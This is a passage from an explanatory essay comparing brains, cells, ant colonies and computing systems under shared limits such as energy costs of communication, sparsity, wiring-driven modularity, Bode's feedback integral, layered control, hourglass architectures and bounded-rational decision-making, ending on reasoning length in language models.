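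The ratio depends heavily on how one counts the energy. A year earlier, the same researchers' preprint *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* had put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much. The line between communication and computation is also unclear. According to Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), about half the energy of a nerve impulse, or spike, goes to the electrical responses it causes in other neurons, which one could count as either communication or computation.

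The gap can be much larger in computer hardware. The 2026 paper *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate by William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and colleagues that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

The figures of 35 and 64,000 aren't comparable, because the first compares shares of the total power used by a working cortex and the second compares two single operations. A chip can also fetch a number once and use it many times. If it used each number in 1,000 additions, the ratio of 64,000 would fall to about 64. How many times a chip can reuse a number depends on the task, so no single ratio applies to all AI hardware.

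Moving information takes more energy than processing it in both brains and chips, and for a similar reason. A nerve impulse has to charge the membrane along the whole length of a fibre, and a chip has to charge the whole length of a wire. This is good evidence of a common physical limit, although the energy needed per millimetre depends on the substrate.

### Sparse activity

One way to save energy is to keep most of the system inactive. Lennie estimated that a single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, and that the energy available for spikes would allow each neuron in the human cortex an average of only 0.16 spikes per second. If a strong signal is 50 spikes per second, at most about one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, with all the others silent.

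The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. When Lennie chose values that all tended to lower the estimated energy used per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. Activity also varies across the cortex. The visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when people watch a flickering scene than when they see little or nothing, and Lennie estimated that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons are active.

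Lennie notes that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human as in a rat, because human neurons are larger and have more connections. But *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the cortex uses the same amount of energy per neuron in mammals from mice to humans. If so, human neurons have to fire less often than rat neurons, because each spike uses more energy. Lennie also concludes, from the lower metabolic rate of human cortex, that fewer of its neurons are active.

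In 1996, William Levy and Robert Baxter showed how the best share of active neurons depends on the energy that spikes use. In a simple version of their argument, each neuron is active with probability *p*. A silent neuron uses 1 unit of energy and an active one uses *c* units. The most information a neuron can carry is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

and the average energy it uses is 1 + (*c* − 1)*p*. Information per unit of energy is greatest when

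*p* = (1 − *p*)<sup>*c*</sup>.

| Energy of an active unit, relative to a silent one | Best share of active units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 16.5% |
| 100 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

Lennie estimates that a neuron uses over 100 times as much energy when firing strongly as when silent, and that the optimum is for about 3% of neurons to be active at once. The same trade-off would lead to a very different design on a substrate where activity took little more energy than silence.

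Many large AI models are also sparse, but in a different way. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. That is about 6%, compared with an optimum of about 3% for the cortex.

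Both percentages are small, but this is weak evidence of a common cause because they measure different things. Lennie's figure is the share of neurons that fire strongly at the same moment, while Mistral's is the share of parameters used to process one token. A data centre that serves many users at once may use most of the experts at the same time. Developers can also choose a different share for their next model without changing the hardware.

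The energy used by inactive parts helps explain why the two kinds of sparsity differ. On an ordinary AI chip, multiplying by zero saves relatively little energy, so keeping single artificial neurons silent has little benefit. Skipping a whole expert can save much more, because the chip doesn't have to fetch that expert's parameters from memory for that token.

AI researchers may also have borrowed from neuroscience. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced the mixture of experts in 1991. In related work that year, they tested a modular network on identifying objects and locating them, two tasks that neuroscientists had linked to separate visual pathways. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues used the design for a practical purpose, adding parameters to very large networks without a proportional increase in computation. Brains and AI models both benefit from sparsity when storing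 abilities takes less energy than using them. This shared energy constraint explains why both are sparse better than it explains the exact percentage active at once.

### Modules and the cost of connections

A network is modular if its parts form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Bassett and colleagues found modules within modules in all the networks they studied, with four levels in the circuit and the worm. They relate this to AI pioneer Herbert Simon's argument that a modular system can adapt one part at a time without disrupting the rest.

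Pressure to limit wiring is another possible cause of modularity. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) tested this by evolving small simulated networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. Networks selected only for performance were not very modular. Those also selected for less wiring were much more modular, and many had separate parts for left and right. They also adapted faster to new tasks, although they had not been selected for that.

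Jascha Achterberg and colleagues (2023) obtained a related result by training networks rather than evolving them. They gave each unit a fixed position in three-dimensional space and trained the network to remember a goal and choose a move towards it. The training penalised long connections and favoured efficient communication across the network. The resulting networks were more modular than ones trained with a penalty that ignored distance, and units with similar functions tended to be close together.

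These experiments are good evidence that a penalty on connections can cause modularity whatever a network is made of, because the researchers changed the penalty and observed the effect. But the networks were software and the researchers chose the size of the penalty, so the results don't show how strong the pressure to limit connections is in a real brain or data centre.

In mammals, the pressure probably increases with brain size. Bassett and colleagues cite studies in which the volume of white matter, which contains the long-distance fibres, grows as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.22 or 1.24. A brain with twice as much grey matter therefore has about 2.3 times as much white matter. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* argues that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to limit their size and energy use. According to *The possibilities of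 conscious experience in light of the dual origin hypothesis*, the primate cortex contains relatively isolated modules, whereas almost all areas of the mouse cortex connect with each other. One would expect this if larger brains saved on connections, though mice and primates differ in many other ways.

Wack (2026) calls the disproportionate growth of white matter a "geometric cost trap" and compares it with the energy that communication uses in AI systems. One example is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its experts are spread over many machines, and its developers restricted each token to experts on at most four of them to reduce traffic between machines. Like the simulated networks, this design keeps more communication local because long-distance communication takes more resources.

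Chips are weaker evidence that pressure to limit wiring produces modules, because engineers also divide circuits into blocks so that separate teams can design, test and reuse them. Brains evolved without design teams, so some of the modularity in chips may have a cause that doesn't apply to brains.

### Neocortex and limbic system in 182 mammals

Brains must also divide their tissue between different kinds of processing. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) compared the neocortex with the limbic system, a group of regions involved in smell, memory and emotion, across 182 mammal species. Because nearly all brain parts are larger in larger brains, they calculated the expected size of each part for a given brain size and examined how actual sizes differed from it.

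Species with an unusually large olfactory system, which processes smells, tended to have a small neocortex (*r* = −0.63) and a large hippocampus (*r* = 0.46). The nine-banded armadillo, for example, finds food by smell. Its olfactory system is 1.5 times the expected size and its hippocampus is twice the expected size, while its neocortex is smaller than expected by a factor of 2.8.

A negative correlation between the sizes of two brain regions doesn't prove a trade-off. Nocturnal animals may need a better sense of smell and have less use for detailed vision, so the sizes would move in opposite directions even if the regions didn't compete for space. These correlations also treat related species as independent data points, as the first test on Darwin's finches did. But Imam and colleagues mention a similar inverse relationship between smell and vision among fruit fly species, which suggests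 the pattern isn't limited to mammals.

Imam and colleagues propose that the two systems need different wiring. Nearby points in a visual scene tend to be similar, and the same is true of touch and of neighbouring sound frequencies, so local connections work well. Smells have no such order, because neighbouring receptor types don't respond alike. To test this, they arranged the activity of artificial networks trained on each sense on a flat sheet, a little like a cortex. On a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfectly ordered), the maps for vision, touch and hearing scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the map for smell scored 0.11. A model of hippocampal memory also produced a disordered map.

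Some of this could reflect borrowing from biology, since the vision, touch and hearing networks started with local connections, a design inspired by research on the visual cortex. So the researchers also trained networks in which every unit could connect to every other. These developed local connections for vision, touch and hearing, and distributed ones for smell. The structure of the data was enough to produce the difference, which is the study's best evidence for a cause that doesn't depend on the substrate.

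Imam and colleagues also simulated evolution in a network with a movable boundary between locally wired and distributed parts. Selecting for smell also enlarged the part for hippocampal memory, even though memory didn't count towards the score. But the model fixed the total number of units and always split one side of the boundary equally between smell and memory. When the smell part grew, the memory part had to grow with it and the other side had to shrink. The simulation therefore shows that a single boundary could explain the pattern in mammals, but not that it does.

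In an interview with SciTechDaily, Imam suggested giving AI systems the brain's built-in wiring to make them learn more efficiently. If engineers do this, the resemblance between those systems and brains will come from copying, so it will no longer be independent evidence of a common limit.

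## Feedback control and coordination in organisms and machines

Limits on energy and wiring affect how brains and chips are built. Other limits affect how well any system can stay on course when disturbed, and engineers have worked these out in most detail for feedback control.

### Feedback and Bode's integral

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, and turns up the heating when the room is too cold. The heating changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. This loop, in which a system's output affects its later input, is called feedback.

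Feedback can make some disturbances worse. Suppose the radiators take ten minutes to respond, and someone leaves the front door open for ten minutes in every twenty. The extra heat arrives after the door has closed and makes the room too hot. The thermostat then turns the heating down, and the radiators cool just as the door opens again. The same thermostat works well in cold weather that lasts all day.

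Let *S*(ω) be the size of the fluctuations with feedback divided by their size without it, for disturbances of frequency ω. If *S* is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and if *S* is 2, feedback doubles it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs who worked on amplifiers, showed in the 1940s that

∫₀<sup>∞</sup> ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another.

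The formula applies to linear systems that behave the same way at all times. In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles the response. The controller can use only present and past measurements. The system must be stable both with and without feedback, and the response around the loop must fade at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². A thermostat that only switches the heating on and off isn't linear, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

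For example, suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. Spreading the resulting amplification evenly over the next 10 radians per second increases disturbances there by 26%, while spreading it over only the next 2 more than triples them.

Delay prevents a designer from spreading the amplification so thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies that it would hardly matter. A controller has to respond weakly to disturbances that are fast compared with its delay, or its late corrections will make the system unstable. A weak response neither damps nor amplifies these disturbances much, so most of the amplification has to occur at lower frequencies.

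Instability makes the limit stricter. When a person balances a stick on one hand, a small tilt grows in proportion to *e*<sup>*pt*</sup>, and the right-hand side of Bode's formula becomes π*p* instead of zero, so amplification must exceed damping. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so its *p* is larger and it is harder to balance.

The formula limits what feedback can achieve, whatever the system is made of, while the internal model principle concerns what a controller must contain. Engineers also found feedback without help from biology. James Watt fitted speed governors to steam engines in the 1780s, well over a century before biologists discovered that cells regulate their enzymes by feedback.

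### Why glycolysis oscillates

Glycolysis is the pathway by which cells break down sugar to make ATP. Under some conditions, the concentrations of its chemicals rise and fall rhythmically. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, explain these oscillations as a side effect of efficient control.

For each molecule of glucose, glycolysis first uses two molecules of ATP and later makes four. ATP inhibits PFK, an enzyme that controls an early step, so production slows when the cell has plenty of ATP. When ATP runs low, PFK speeds up. But the step PFK controls uses ATP, so speeding it up worsens the shortage until the later steps produce more.

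Chandra and colleagues reduce this to a model with two changing quantities, ATP and the intermediate chemicals. Let *h* be the strength of ATP's feedback on PFK, *k* the speed of the later reaction, and *g* the strength of a second feedback, on the enzyme for that later reaction. If demand for ATP rises by a small fraction *d* and stays there, the ATP level eventually falls by

*d* / (*h* − 1),

but the system is stable only if

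0 < *h* − 1 < *k* + 2*g*.

Stronger feedback therefore holds ATP closer to its target, until the feedback is strong enough to make the pathway oscillate. The table shows this for *k* = 3 with no second feedback.

| Feedback strength *h* | Lasting fall in ATP after a 10% rise in demand | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | Settles quickly |
| 3 | 5% | Fluctuates before settling |
| 4 | 3.3% (the limit) | Keeps oscillating |

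The cell can raise the limit by making *k* larger, which takes more enzyme or a better one, or by using the second feedback, which takes a more complex enzyme. With *g* = 1, *h* can approach 6 before oscillations begin, and ATP can fall by as little as about 2%. If *h* − 1 is less than 2*g*, the pathway is stable however slow the later reaction is, and most estimates for real cells are in this range.

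Chandra and colleagues show that even an arbitrarily complex linear controller acting on PFK can't avoid the problem, because it is subject to a stricter form of Bode's integral. Because the pathway uses ATP before making it, the amplification must fall mostly at frequencies below about *k*/*q*, where *q* is the amount of ATP used at the start (1 in the example). For the values in the table, the peak of *S* can't be lower than about 1.55. Doubling *k* to 6 lowers this bound to about 1.3.

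To test the theory, the team grew yeast in ethanol, which lowers the amount of some of the later enzymes, then briefly starved it and gave it glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling, as the model predicts for a low *k*, but cells grown in glucose did not fluctuate. None of the cells kept oscillating, and sustained oscillations had previously appeared only in dense suspensions of yeast or in extracts from broken cells. The results fit the theory, but the model is too simple to make many quantitative predictions about real cells.

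The oscillations may also have uses. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* cites evidence that they help to keep ATP high relative to ADP, its used form. *Glucose Oscillations Can Activate an Endogenous Oscillator in Pancreatic Islets* presents a model in which the oscillations drive bursts of electrical activity in the pancreas's beta cells, which release insulin. An oscillation that began as a side effect could later have acquired a function.

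Chandra and colleagues applied engineers' mathematics to glycolysis, a pathway that had already evolved. Engineers did not copy it from the cell or invent it separately. The pathway is similar in species from bacteria to humans because they inherited it, so they all count as one case. The reason to think other systems face the same limit is the proof, which should apply wherever a system must use some of its product to make more.

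### Fast reflexes and slow planning

Bode's integral assumes that a controller can't know about disturbances in advance. Chandra and colleagues note that sight and hearing can greatly ease such limits by providing warning. A mountain biker can see a bend coming, but often feels a bump only when the wheel hits it. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) argues that this difference is why the nervous system combines fast, coarse reflexes with slow, accurate planning.

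The trade-off starts in the nerves, where thick fibres conduct faster than thin ones but fewer fit in the same space. The vestibular nerve, which carries signals about head movement from the inner ear, has about 20,000 fibres with an average diameter of 3 micrometres. The optic nerve takes up similar space but has about a million fibres averaging 0.6 micrometres. The reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, while tracking a moving object by sight takes about 100. This is why a hand waving at one or two cycles per second blurs, but a still hand stays sharp even when the head shakes faster.

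In their model, a nerve with a delay of *T*<sub>*s*</sub> carries *R* = λ*T*<sub>*s*</sub> bits per time step, where λ reflects the space and energy available. If *T* is the delay that remains after subtracting any advance warning, the worst error relative to the size of the disturbance is at least

max(0, *T*) + 1/(2<sup>*R*</sup> − 1).

The first term is the error from reacting late, and the second is the error from coarse signals. Suppose λ is 1, the only delay is in the nerve, and the rider sees bends 10 steps ahead but gets no warning of bumps.

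| Nerve | Error from bumps | Error from bends |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and coarse: 1 step, 1 bit per step | 2 | 1 |
| Slow and accurate: 10 steps, 10 bits per step | 10.001 | 0.001 |

If bumps and bends are equally large and the errors add, using the fast nerve for bumps and the slow one for bends gives a total error of about 2. Two fast nerves give 3, and two slow ones about 10. Using the best intermediate nerve for both jobs still gives about 2.6.

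Nakahira and colleagues tested whether the errors from bumps and bends add by having four people steer along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the steering wheel to imitate bumps. The error with both bumps and bends correlated with the sum of the errors from each alone (*r* = 0.57), and the two did not differ statistically significantly. This is modest support, since the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and a study of four people could easily miss a real difference.

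In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the steering, restricted it to a few positions, or did both. When they did both, finer steering came with more delay. The errors from delay and coarse steering again roughly added, and people did best with moderate delay and moderately fine steering. But the software imposed this trade-off, so the experiment shows how people perform under it and doesn't establish that their nerves are subject to it. The participants also sat still, whereas on a real trail bumps shake the head and make bends harder to see.

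Engineers often use a similar arrangement, with a slow path planner above a fast, simple controller. They developed it partly on their own, to meet the needs of industrial control, but some roboticists borrowed from animals. Rodney Brooks, for example, modelled his layered robots of the 1980s on insects. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) also compares layered control with virtual memory, which combines a computer's small, fast memory with its large, slow storage. This match is looser, because virtual memory trades speed against capacity rather than accuracy.

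Adding more fibres to an optical cable doesn't slow the light, so the limit on nerve fibres doesn't apply there. A machine may still need layers of control because planning takes longer than reacting, and decisions involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. But a machine with a fast enough planner could manage without a separate reflex in situations where an animal would need one.

### The hourglass pattern

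In an hourglass pattern, many inputs and outputs connect through a few shared intermediates. In 2004, Marie Csete and John Doyle described this pattern in metabolism and called it a bow tie. Cells break down many foods into about a dozen small molecules and a few carriers such as ATP, then use these to build and power everything else. On the internet, email, video and web pages all travel by the Internet Protocol, which can run over fibre, copper wire or radio.

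Sharing intermediates reduces the number of connections. A cell that turned each of 100 foods directly into each of 100 products would need 10,000 routes. If every route passed through 12 shared intermediates, it would need 2,400. A cell that gained the enzymes for a new food could also make all its existing products from it. But a failure in the middle affects everything. Cyanide, for example, is deadly because it blocks the main way that human cells make ATP.

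Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, observes that arguments for the hourglass design have usually been informal. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) summarises a more formal result, the Hourglass Theorem. If the shared middle layer guarantees more, it can support more applications, but fewer technologies can provide it. For example, the Internet Protocol doesn't guarantee that data will arrive on time. Such a guarantee would help video calls, but many networks couldn't provide it. This trade-off follows from the logic of layers, so it applies whatever the layers are made of.

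The theorem doesn't explain how a narrow middle arises. In 2011, Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis proposed EvoArch, a model in which internet protocols survive according to how much depends on them. Protocols in the same layer compete if they support many of the same things in the layer above. Near the bottom, each protocol supports nearly everything above it, so none has a large lead. Near the top, protocols are specialised and rarely compete. In the middle, they overlap enough to compete but differ enough in popularity for a few to eliminate the rest.

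This model produces an hourglass structure from competition and the assumption that higher layers are more specialised. The surviving protocols needn't be the best designs. A protocol can last because so much already depends on it that it is hard to replace.

*Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) describes another explanation, in which a narrow middle emerges when the relationship between inputs and outputs is compressible. For example, if 100 outputs depend on 100 inputs only through two combinations of those inputs, two intermediates are enough to produce all the outputs. On this account, the number of intermediates depends on the task, and a task that can't be compressed won't produce an hourglass.

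The internet's designers didn't copy metabolism, so the two hourglasses have separate origins. But cells inherited their central metabolism from common ancestors, which leaves few independent examples. Researchers also made the comparison afterwards, and had to decide what counts as a layer in a cell because chemical reactions have no set boundaries like the ones engineers gave the internet.

### Ant foraging and internet traffic

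Ant colonies and the internet both adjust their activity without central control. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, studied harvester ants in New Mexico. These ants lose water while searching the desert for scattered seeds and get water by digesting the fat in the seeds, so searching when food is scarce can waste water. Foragers almost always search until they find a seed, so they return at a higher rate when there is more food. Ants waiting in the entrance tunnel sense this rate through brief contacts with their antennae.

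In the model, time passes in short steps. Let *A*<sub>*n*</sub> be the number of ants that return with food in step *n*, and *D*<sub>*n*</sub> the number that leave. The average rate of leaving is

α<sub>*n*</sub> = max(α<sub>*n*−1</sub> − *qD*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *cA*<sub>*n*</sub> − *d*, α<sub>min</sub>).

Each returning ant adds *c* to the rate at which ants leave the nest. Each departing ant subtracts *q*, because fewer ants are then waiting near the entrance. The rate also falls by *d* at each step, but never goes below a small minimum. If *d* is zero, as in the published simulations, the rate settles when about *c*/*q* ants leave for each one that returns.

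The researchers tested this in 62 trials with 13 colonies by keeping returning foragers out of the nest for a few minutes. Fewer ants then left, and departures recovered after returns resumed. With *c* fitted separately to each trial, the model followed these changes reasonably well. But departures tracked returns more closely in the model than in real colonies, probably because the model leaves out influences such as the shape of the nest. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013) used artificial ants to identify the signal in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, and found that more ants went out only when the smells of food and a forager were combined.

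The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) regulates how fast computers send data over the internet. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and the sender speeds up when acknowledgements arrive quickly and slows down when they don't. Carey (2012) reports that Balaji Prabhakar, a computer scientist, saw no connection when the biologist Deborah Gordon first told him about the ants, but recognised the resemblance the next day. He called the ants' algorithm "essentially the same" as TCP's.

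That comparison overstates the similarity between TCP and ant foraging. Classic TCP halves its sending rate when it detects a lost packet, and the ant model has no such rule. Carey also reports that foragers stop leaving after 20 minutes without any returns, much as TCP stops sending when a connection fails. The published model wouldn't reproduce this, because some ants always leave at the minimum rate. The problems also differ, since senders can cause the congestion that slows them down, whereas *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* notes that foraging doesn't quickly deplete the food across a colony's whole area.

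The use of returning signals to set an outgoing rate arose independently in ants and in TCP. An expert on computer networks read part of the closer match into the biology. The 2012 paper is more cautious. It never mentions TCP and draws only an analogy with computer networks and other systems, and the details of that analogy need further work.

Different individual rules can also produce similar colony behaviour. Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency*, studied ants that adjust how often they forage according to the colony's hunger. They had earlier suggested that each forager senses how much food she is carrying and how fast she is giving it away. Their new analysis suggests that a simple rule for moving around the nest could have the same effect.

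### Fly bristles and wireless networks

In a wireless network, it is often useful to choose some devices as local leaders. No two leaders should be neighbours, and every device that isn't a leader should have one as a neighbour. Computer scientists call such a set of leaders a maximal independent set. In a row of five devices, the first, third and fifth would work, and so would the second and fifth. Identical devices need some randomness to solve this problem in general, because under a fixed rule two neighbours in the same position would always make the same choice.

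*A Biological Solution to a Fundamental Distributed Computing Problem* (Afek, Alon et al., 2011) describes how developing flies solve a version of this problem. Certain cells in a fly pupa can each start a sensory bristle. A cell that does so uses the protein Delta to stop its neighbours from doing the same, which spaces the bristles apart.

Computer scientists had fast randomised algorithms for the problem by 1986, but these needed longer messages and information about how many neighbours were still undecided. The fly cells seem to manage without either, and Afek and colleagues derived an algorithm from them.

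1. Each undecided device sends a one-bit signal with a small probability.
2. If it sent a signal and heard none from its neighbours, it becomes a leader and announces this. Its neighbours then drop out.
3. The devices repeat this many times, then double the probability and start again, until the probability reaches 1.

If no device has more than eight neighbours, for example, the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and then 1. Starting low keeps crowded devices from constantly interrupting each other, and most of them have dropped out by the time the probability is high.

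This method comes from biology. According to Communications of the ACM, the project began when Ziv Bar-Joseph, one of the researchers, visited a colleague's laboratory and heard a student describe how cells acquire their roles. Noga Alon, who had helped invent one of the 1986 algorithms, told Carnegie Mellon University (2011) that he couldn't believe "we did not think of this 25 years ago".

The team also attributed some of the algorithm to the fly without conclusive evidence. They filmed 20 clusters of cells and compared the timing of the cells' choices with four models, two of which fitted. In one, cells accumulate protein at a fixed rate, which the team judged unsuitable for computer networks. In the other, bursts of protein production become more likely over time, which resembles the existing computer algorithms. They based their algorithm on the second model, but the fly data couldn't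 show which of the two the cells use.

The first version was slower than the 1986 algorithms because its running time grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of devices, instead of the logarithm itself. *Feedback from nature* (Scott, Jeavons and Xu, 2012) removed this disadvantage by borrowing another feature of the cells. Each device adjusts its own probability in response to its neighbours' signals, instead of following a fixed schedule.

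*Distributed Information Processing in Biological and Computational Systems* (Navlakha and Bar-Joseph, 2015) suggests that cells and wireless sensors can use the same method because both have little energy, can exchange only simple messages, and have to keep working when some of their members fail. Conventional computer networks can send longer messages and are usually designed for speed. There is therefore much less reason for computers in a data centre, which have fast cables and plenty of power, to coordinate like fly cells.

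## Deciding and learning with limited time and memory

Delay limits how well feedback can work, and thinking adds delay. An animal that takes a minute to work out the best escape from a predator may be caught before it moves. Animals and machines therefore have to decide how long to think as well as what to do, and they have to fit what they learn into a limited memory.

### The best program for a given machine

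In the classical theory of rationality, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that no agent can do this in a complicated world, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. A chess program might be certain to find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could first work out how long to think about each decision, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

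Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action. Let *L*(*M*) be the set of programs that a machine *M* can run, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the value of the outcome when *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. A program in *L*(*M*) is bounded-optimal if no other program in *L*(*M*) has a higher *V*.

Suppose a game deducts one point for every minute of thought. One program finds a move worth 10 points after five minutes, so it scores 5. Another finds a move worth 8 points almost at once. If the machine can run only these two, the second is bounded-optimal, although it never finds the best move. On a machine ten times as fast, the first program needs half a minute, scores 9.5 and becomes the better choice. The best design therefore depends on the machine, even under the same definition of optimality.

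Limits can also change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would do better if both cooperated, but each gains by betraying the other. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, they betray each other every time. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both players betray then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can sustain almost complete cooperation.

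Psychologists call a similar idea resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, as the one that maximises

E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*)],

where *u* is the value of the resulting decision, *t* is the time the heuristic takes, *ρ* is the mental resources it ties up, and *λ* is what those resources would be worth elsewhere. They don't think people solve this equation in their heads. Evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic already, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the rest, if all its payoffs are above $5.

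### Whether any behaviour could count as optimal

A theorist who is free to choose which limits to assume can describe any behaviour as optimal. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. A theorist could call this a mistake, or the best possible decision for a mind that represents probabilities inaccurately.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers have to support each assumed limit with evidence or test it. They present resource rationality as a way to generate hypotheses and do not claim that people are perfectly resource-rational. They also accept that the field needs a more principled way to identify limits.

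The theory can fail a test if researchers fix in advance what people lose by taking longer to decide. In some experiments, people earn points by judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, and they choose how long to look before answering. Because the experimenters set the rewards and delays, they can calculate how long a person should look to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths cite a finding by Holmes and Cohen that people look for longer than this. People could still be behaving optimally if they dislike errors more than the lost points justify, but that is a new claim and would need its own test.

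Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, accepts the objection and builds on it. If anything that impairs performance counts as a constraint, every agent is optimal relative to its constraints, and the useful question is which constraints it has. Fleig-Goldstein recommends assuming as few as possible and adding one only when it is needed to explain someone's behaviour. If a person's memory has a limit, a long enough list of words will reveal it. If it has no limit, no experiment can refute the claim that it has one, because the limit might appear with the next, longer list. A researcher who starts by assuming no limit can therefore correct that assumption if it is wrong.

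This defends the method well, but it makes optimality an assumption that no result can refute. If brains and machines are both optimal in this sense, that doesn't give us a reason to expect them to be alike. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know its constraints beforehand, and that knowledge was also missing from Dittrich and Kinne's shared frontier.

### When to stop gathering evidence

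Mathematicians have worked out the exact best stopping rule for one simple kind of decision. Abraham Wald developed this rule, called the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the lead of heads over tails matters, so 20 heads and 12 tails are as convincing as 8 heads and no tails. The test is to keep flipping until one side leads by *k*, and then to decide in favour of that side. The chance of an error is

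*e* = 1/(1 + 1.5<sup>*k*</sup>).

The lead grows by an average of 0.2 per flip in the right direction, so the average number of flips is *k*(1 − 2*e*)/0.2.

| Lead required | Average number of flips | Errors | Flips needed for the same accuracy if the number is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 3.8% | about 75 |
| 12 | 59 | 0.8% | about 140 |

The test needs about half as many flips as one with a fixed number of flips because it stops early when the evidence is clear. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer flips on average, which makes this a mathematical limit, like Bode's integral.

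The best lead depends on how bad an error is relative to the resources a flip takes. If an error is as bad as 740 flips, the best lead is 10, which takes about 48 flips and gives 1.7% errors. For an agent whose flips take 100 times fewer resources, the best lead is 21, which takes about 105 flips and gives 0.02% errors. Both agents should use the same rule, and the 100-fold difference in resources per flip only about doubles the number of flips.

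The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick judgements, is a continuous version of this test. Some of the best evidence that brains do something like it comes from monkeys that watch moving dots and report their direction by looking left or right. Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen (2002) recorded neurons in a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements. The neurons' activity rose faster when the motion was clearer and reached about the same level just before each answer, as expected if the decision ends at a threshold. But when Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) temporarily silenced this area, the monkeys' choices hardly changed. The neurons may therefore reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

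Honeybee colonies also seem to accumulate evidence when they choose a new home. Scouts inspect possible sites and dance to recruit other scouts to the ones they favour, and the swarm moves when enough scouts have gathered at one site. Thomas Seeley and colleagues (2012) found that scouts also butt bees that are dancing for a rival site, which makes them stop dancing. Competing groups of neurons suppress each other in a similar way in many models of decisions in the brain. James Marshall and colleagues (2009) showed that a colony could in principle come close to the optimal test, but only if scouts switch directly from one site to another.

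Bees and monkeys did not inherit this method from a common ancestor, since a swarm's decision takes place between animals and a monkey's inside one. The case for convergence is fairly good for accumulation and mutual suppression. It is weaker for optimality, because Wald's proof covers a choice between two hypotheses, while a swarm often compares many sites that differ in quality.

### Reasoning length in language models

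Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their answers often improve when they write more steps. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" whenever their model *s1* was about to finish, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%.

Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tend to write the most on the problems that take people the longest. The models were not trained to match human response times, so this is some evidence of a common trade-off. But harder problems need more steps under almost any method, so we can infer little from the match about how similar the methods are.

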